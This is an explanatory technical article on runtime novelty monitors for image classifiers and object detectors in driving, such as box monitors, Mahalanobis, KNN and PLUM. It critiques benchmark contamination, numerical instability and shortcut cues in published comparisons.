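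The more likely source is the next step, in which the detector inverts the matrix. If two neurons always have the same value apart from rounding errors, their difference might have a variance of $10^{-12}$ on one processor and exactly zero on the other. Inverting the matrix turns $10^{-12}$ into $10^{12}$, so if the two neurons differ by 0.001 for a new input, this adds a million to its squared distance. On the other processor, the same difference adds nothing if the inversion method ignores directions with zero variance.

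If this is the cause, the plain Mahalanobis score is fragile whenever some neurons are nearly redundant. A standard remedy is to add a small constant to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix. Box monitors don't have this problem because they don't invert a matrix. A change of 0.000001 in a neuron's value can change their verdict only on inputs that are already at the edge of a box.

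The GPU results are probably closer to what the method should produce. They resemble the reversed results for KNN and ViM, which also detect inverted digits and photographs almost perfectly. But a user who ran the same comparison on a CPU would have concluded that Mahalanobis distance is useless for this network.

Since 2024, Monitizer's developers have replaced both Mahalanobis monitors with new versions in the tool's AUROC evaluation, and the module list keeps the old ones under separate names. The developers give no reason for the change, though the unstable results would justify it. The documentation contains no new comparison with the rewritten monitors, and the package page for Monitizer 0.0.1 still cites only the 2024 paper.

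Anyone can check the original results with *Artifact for Paper (2024)*, a 10.7 GB reproduction package with the tool's code, dependencies and experiment scripts. Checking the sign of each score would take little work, but getting a fair result for boxes would take more because the tool would need a way to enlarge them.

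## Tests on driving scenes and object detectors

The networks in the earlier tests assign one class to a whole image. A car's camera shows many things at once, so driving systems use *object detectors*, networks that draw a rectangle around each object they find and assign the object to a known class. A monitor for an object detector has to check each rectangle separately, which makes both the monitoring and the test data harder to get right.

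### One verdict per object

The literature calls these rectangles *bounding boxes*, or just boxes. Each one is four numbers that give an object's position in the image. They are unrelated to the boxes of a box monitor, each of which consists of a pair of limits for every watched neuron.

A monitored detector works in three steps.

1. The detector proposes rectangles and discards those that it takes for background.
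2. For each remaining rectangle, it computes a feature vector and a class.
3. The monitor reads that vector and accepts or rejects the class. The other objects in the image keep their own verdicts.

False alarms add up under this scheme. If a street scene contains 20 known objects and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, 64% of such images will have at least one false alarm. At ten images per second, the monitor will raise an average of ten false alarms per second.

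Unlike a classifier, an object detector can reject an unknown object by treating it as background. When it instead labels the object as a known class, Wu, Cheng and their co-authors call the result a hallucination. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD100K that detected more than 1,000 pedestrians in a collection of horse pictures. Another detector detected birds in green, leafy backgrounds, apparently because birds in its training images often sat in trees.

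The detector's settings determine how many unknown objects reach the monitor. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, computes a background score for each rectangle but does not normally use it. When Wu, He and colleagues discarded every rectangle that scored highest as background, precision on BDD100K rose from 61% to 76% and recall fell from 72% to 64%.

The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues lists four errors an object detector can make: missing an object, reporting one that isn't there, giving an object the wrong class, and giving it the wrong size. A monitor that reads the features of detected objects cannot catch a missed object, because the detector has drawn no rectangle around it.

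### Box monitors on Faster R-CNN and YOLO

*BAM* (Wu, He, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) extends the box monitor to object detection and presents it as a simple alternative to methods that change the network's architecture and training loss. The monitor is added to Faster R-CNN, where it checks each object after the detector has classified it and relabels as novel any it rejects.

The paper presents the monitor as suitable for real-time use. If a camera delivers ten images per second, the detector and the monitor together have 100 milliseconds to process each image.

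He, Wu and Bensalem followed in 2024 with an exploratory study of box monitors on YOLO, a family of fast detectors that find and classify objects in one pass. A later paper by Wu, He and colleagues gives two incompatible accounts of the results. Its introduction reports a substantial drop in performance compared with Faster R-CNN, but its related-work section calls the results on YOLO considerably superior.

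The designers of the Gaussian monitor also turned to object detection in *Runtime monitoring for out-of-distribution detection in object detection neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský, Rieder and Schmidt, 2023), which Azeem and colleagues cite alongside the original Gaussian monitor for classifiers.

### Known objects in "novel" images

Most comparisons on object detectors use the test data released with VOS, a method that retrains the detector on artificial outliers. The familiar data come from BDD100K or from PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs. The novel data are photographs that supposedly contain no object of a known class, drawn from two larger collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages. The labels apply to whole images, so every detection in a "novel" image counts as a novel object.

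Wu, He and colleagues found that about 13% of the objects detected in these images belong to known classes. For example, one image contains ordinary cars, and a monitor that correctly accepts one of them is marked as having missed a novel object. A detector that finds more cars produces more of these wrongly counted errors. If it finds 90% of known objects and an image contains three, the expected number of such errors is 2.7.

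A short calculation shows how much this can distort FPR95. Suppose that 13% of the "novel" detections are known objects and that the monitor accepts 95% of those, as it does of the familiar ones. If its true FPR95 is $f$, the measured value is

$$0.87 f + 0.13 \times 0.95 = 0.87 f + 0.124.$$

A perfect monitor would thus appear to miss 12.4% of novel objects. Monitors that actually miss 20% and 40% would appear to miss about 30% and 47%, so the contamination shrinks the differences between monitors but keeps their order. The order could change if some monitors reject known objects merely because they come from an unfamiliar set of photographs, since those monitors would get credit for rejecting objects mislabelled as novel.

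The familiar images, conversely, contain unlabelled penguins, camels and other unknown objects, which the detector sometimes mistakes for known ones. When an evaluator uses these images to set the threshold, a monitor that rejects a camel is counted as raising a false alarm.

For example, suppose that 30 of 1,000 detections in the familiar images are unknown objects and that they have the 30 highest novelty scores. A threshold set to reject 5% of the detections rejects these 30 and only 20 of the 970 known objects. The false-alarm rate is therefore 2.1% instead of the intended 5%. Because the threshold is looser than intended, the monitor misses more novel objects in the test.

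Wu, He and colleagues measured this effect by removing such outliers from the familiar data. For a YOLO detector trained on BDD100K, the FPR95 for near novelty improved from 87% to 73% with softmax confidence, from 70% to 60% with KNN, from 76% to 68% with the Mahalanobis score, and from 78% to 74% with the box monitor. It barely changed with energy, going from 88% to 87%.

This correction is fair only if the removed detections are unknown objects. Removing known objects that look unusual would also lower FPR95, because the remaining familiar data would be easier to recognize as familiar.

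### Results on the corrected images

Wu, He and colleagues replaced the contaminated data with a near and a far test set, each with about 1,000 OpenImages photographs. They ran a separate detector over the candidate images, removed those in which it found known classes, and inspected the rest by hand.

They then compared monitors on YOLO, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based RT-DETR. Before this comparison, they fine-tuned each detector on images of objects that resemble the known classes but were labelled as background. The monitors therefore checked only the unknown objects that the fine-tuned detectors still mistook for known classes.

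The table gives FPR95 in percent, so lower is better. For YOLO, it shows the results without outliers in the familiar data.

| Detector, familiar data | Novelty | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Box monitor | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, BDD100K | near | 73 | 87 | 68 | 74 | 60 |
| YOLO, BDD100K | far | 74 | 87 | 82 | 67 | 55 |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | near | 77 | 95 | 79 | 74 | 54 |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | far | 74 | 94 | 79 | 72 | 56 |
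| YOLO, PASCAL-VOC | near | 67 | 90 | 58 | 38 | 41 |
| YOLO, PASCAL-VOC | far | 67 | 91 | 69 | 51 | 46 |
| RT-DETR, PASCAL-VOC | near | 70 | 98 | 49 | 39 | 40 |
| RT-DETR, PASCAL-VOC | far | 68 | 97 | 53 | 50 | 49 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | near | 68 | 61 | 50 | 63 | 59 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | far | 79 | 56 | 56 | 47 | 42 |

The box monitor beats softmax confidence in nine of the ten rows, energy in nine, and the Mahalanobis score in eight, but KNN beats the box monitor in eight. KNN leads by 12 to 20 points on driving data, while the two are nearly level in three of the PASCAL-VOC rows. The paper comes from the five researchers who invented the box monitor, and they chose KNN for their final system. The result deserves some trust because it goes against their earlier method.

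Even so, none of the monitors is good enough on driving data. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per object, the box monitor accepts about seven in ten of the remaining unknown objects, and KNN accepts more than half.

Energy may fail on YOLO and RT-DETR because it was designed for a softmax, in which the classes compete, while many detectors score every class separately. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, leave out both energy and softmax confidence on the Deformable DETR detector for this reason. On Faster R-CNN, which does use a softmax, energy beats softmax confidence in both rows. The box monitor's large lead over energy on YOLO and RT-DETR is therefore weak evidence for the box monitor.

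The table has no BDD100K rows for Faster R-CNN because the published ones appear to be a copying error. All 14 values are identical to those for RT-DETR, to four decimal places, and the counts of accepted objects show that they belong to RT-DETR. With that detector, KNN accepted 525 of 967 near objects (54.3%) and 240 of 426 far ones (56.3%), which match the published values exactly. With Faster R-CNN, it accepted 207 of 394 (52.5%) and 167 of 242 (69.0%). The correct figures for the other monitors on Faster R-CNN can't be recovered this way, so the study has no usable driving results for the box monitor on Faster R-CNN, the detector it was first built for.

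Some of the samples are also small. Fine-tuning left the YOLO detector with only 133 detections in the near set and 85 in the far set for BDD100K. In the first row, the box monitor trails softmax confidence by only one object, 98 accepted against 97. KNN accepted 80, which is a more convincing difference.

An earlier version of the study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, covers the same four combinations of YOLO, familiar data and novelty, so it gives a rough idea of how stable the results are. Some of its FPR95 values differ from the later ones by as much as 16 points, but the order of KNN and the box monitor is the same in all four combinations.

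The labels "near" and "far" don't reliably indicate difficulty here. With YOLO trained on PASCAL-VOC, the box monitor missed 38% of near objects and 51% of far ones. The Mahalanobis score also did worse on far objects for both familiar datasets.

KNN adds only 0.30 milliseconds and 4 MB of memory to the YOLO system. The 0.30 milliseconds appears to be the time for one object, because the reported speed is about 3,376 predictions per second. Checking 20 objects one after another would then take about 6 milliseconds.

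### Size, image borders and scenery

Even with cleaner labels, a monitor with one threshold for all bounding boxes may reject a car because it is small or partly out of view. Lee, Park and Kang point out that a detector's neuron values depend on the size of the bounding box and on whether the edge of the image cuts off the object.

Their example uses a single distance score with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar objects average 10 in small rectangles and 0 in large ones, and unknown objects score 2 higher in each. If a monitor compares only objects of equal size, AUROC is 92%. With all sizes together, half of the pairs still have equal sizes. In a quarter, a small unknown object easily outscores a large familiar one, and in the last quarter a large unknown object scores far below a small familiar one. The overall AUROC is

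$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.92) + \tfrac{1}{4}(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0) = 0.71.$$

A box monitor would have the same weakness if this score were a neuron value. One box around all familiar objects would run from about −3 to 13, and nearly every large unknown object would fall inside it. Separate boxes for small and large rectangles would fix this, and clustering might too, but either would cause more false alarms.

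Lee, Park and Kang apply the idea to the Mahalanobis score in a method they call PLUM. It works as follows.

1. Take the features inside the rectangle from the last layer of the network's general-purpose part, before the layers built only to find the known classes, and scale the vector to length 1.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.
3. Correct the distance for the remaining effect of size, and rank the result among familiar rectangles of similar size that also touch, or also don't touch, the edge of the image.
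4. Reject the object if its rank is in the most unusual 5%.

In one case, the detector mistook a giraffe for a horse with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave the giraffe a rank of 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse. A zebra that closely resembled a horse still passed.

The next table shows their results for Faster R-CNN with BDD100K as the familiar data. Each pair of numbers gives the results for novel images from MS-COCO and OpenImages, in that order. SAFE trains a small extra network on the detector's inner layers. The "worst group" column gives the highest false-alarm rate among groups of rectangles with similar size and contact with the image edge, when the overall rate is 5%. The last column checks for shortcuts by showing how many percentage points AUROC is from 50%, the value it should have on rectangles that contain no object.

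| Detector | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | Worst group (%) | Off by, without objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8 / 79.0 | 75.9 / 77.1 | 46.0 | 6.4 / 5.1 |
| ODIN | 62.8 / 59.5 | 74.4 / 76.2 | 60.7 | 10.7 / 11.3 |
| Energy | 60.0 / 56.0 | 77.5 / 79.2 | 52.9 | 13.7 / 15.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 57.0 / 59.5 | 88.1 / 87.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 / 26.7 |
| KNN | 42.5 / 39.4 | 90.1 / 90.8 | 22.7 | 7.9 / 4.2 |
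| VOS | 45.9 / 37.0 | 86.5 / 88.7 | 66.8 | 12.8 / 13.1 |
| SAFE | 23.9 / 14.0 | 92.0 / 95.3 | 24.1 | 43.3 / 43.5 |
| PLUM | 24.4 / 13.9 | 95.1 / 97.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 / 5.9 |

An overall false-alarm rate of 5% is evidently a poor guide to performance on the objects that matter most to a driver. About 89% of the familiar detections in BDD100K are smaller than roughly 112 by 112 pixels, so they dominate the average. The energy-based detector could reject half of the familiar objects in one group without a visible change in the overall rate. Objects at the edge of the image can be the closest ones, such as a car in the next lane.

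SAFE's results look excellent except in the last column, which shows that it separates driving images from everyday photographs almost as well when there is no object to look at. Lee, Park and Kang also tested SAFE with PASCAL-VOC as the training data, but took both the known and the unknown objects from MS-COCO. Its AUROC fell by 28.4 points, from 78.6% on the standard test to roughly chance.

A monitor can also use the edge of the image as a shortcut. With Deformable DETR, only 2.7% of the familiar detections in BDD100K touch the edge, compared with about a third of the novel ones. A monitor that only checked for this contact would have an AUROC of about 65%. PLUM excludes this cue, which lowers its AUROC on that detector from 95.8% to 94.4%, and the lower number is the better estimate of how well it recognises unknown objects.

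PLUM's results need some caution. With PASCAL-VOC as the familiar data and OpenImages as the novel data, its AUROC on rectangles without objects was 73.5%, so it was partly recognising the photographs rather than the objects in them. The experiment also keeps the original labels, which count every detection in a novel image as novel. If 13% of those objects actually belonged to known classes, PLUM's FPR95 of 13.9% would be close to perfect.

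### Rankings after the corrections

The most consistent result is that KNN outperforms the box monitor on driving data. Wu, He and colleagues found this with YOLO, before and after removing outliers and for both near and far novelty, and again with RT-DETR. On PASCAL-VOC, the ranking of the methods depends on the test set and the object detector.

The box monitor's advantage over softmax confidence also mostly holds, although softmax matched it on near novelty with YOLO and BDD100K after the outliers were removed. Its advantage over the Mahalanobis score is less certain, because that score depends heavily on how it is applied. On PASCAL-VOC, Lee, Park and Kang measured an average AUROC of 58.5% for the Mahalanobis score at a layer near the output. Using an earlier layer added 15.7 points and comparing rectangles of similar size added 6.5, but making both changes added 34.5. Their comparison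 included no abstraction monitor, so it doesn't show how the same changes would affect the box monitor.

VOS also looks weaker than it first did. Lee, Park and Kang find that KNN, which doesn't require retraining the detector, does about as well as VOS on BDD100K. They also cite work by Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi in which most of VOS's advantage disappears when the familiar and novel objects both come from MS-COCO.

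Fine-tuning the YOLO detector reduced its detections on novel inputs more than the monitors did. In the near set, fine-tuning cut detections from 701 to 133 and lowered detection quality by about one percentage point, whereas KNN on the original detector cut them to 363. In the far set, fine-tuning cut detections from 666 to 85, and KNN cut them to 371. Fine-tuning and KNN together left 80 detections in the near set and 47 in the far set.

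Reducing hallucinations this way has a drawback for driving, because the detector learns to treat unknown objects as background. A horse that it used to report as a pedestrian may no longer appear in its output. A car might brake for the false pedestrian, but it won't brake for an object classified as background unless another sensor detects it. The hallucination count improves even if the car then fails to brake for the horse.

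### Recorded images and moving cars

Wu, He and colleagues tested their monitors on individual recorded images, as did Lee, Park and Kang. The evaluation of *BAM* also used recorded datasets. None of these experiments tested a monitor in a moving vehicle or on continuous video.

On video, a monitor's usefulness also depends on how quickly it detects a perception error, a delay that Cheng and colleagues stress. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres between images taken at ten per second. If the monitor waits for five suspicious images in a row to avoid false alarms, the car travels about seven metres in the meantime. Waiting also reduces false alarms less than it would if errors were independent, because another car seen from almost the same angle in all five images will probably cause the same false alarm in each.

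Video contains information that a single image lacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, build a monitor that checks the detector's outputs without reading neuron values. One part records which labels occurred in each region of the training images, over a limited number of past images. Another part uses an abstract version of the tracking algorithm, which links detections of the same object over time, to check whether the linked detections are consistent. Such checks could flag a pedestrian detected high in the sky or an object whose label changes from car to bus.

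Chen and colleagues tested a prototype on public object-detection datasets. In *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions*, Yan, Li and colleagues take a similar approach and conclude that abstractions from labels and image sequences are a workable way to monitor detectors. These monitors flag implausible output, so they could miss an unknown object that the detector consistently reports as a pedestrian in a plausible place. They could complement a box monitor or KNN, which use the object's features.

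The choice of novel images also limits the recorded tests. A BDD100K detector has to reject objects in photographs from MS-COCO or OpenImages, which differ from road images in camera, scenery and framing. In traffic, the same camera would photograph the unknown object on an ordinary street, among familiar cars. A direct test would use road images from one camera, with labels on every known and unknown object, including those the detector misses. It would also have to measure what the car does after a warning, since the object in a rejected bounding box may still be in the way.
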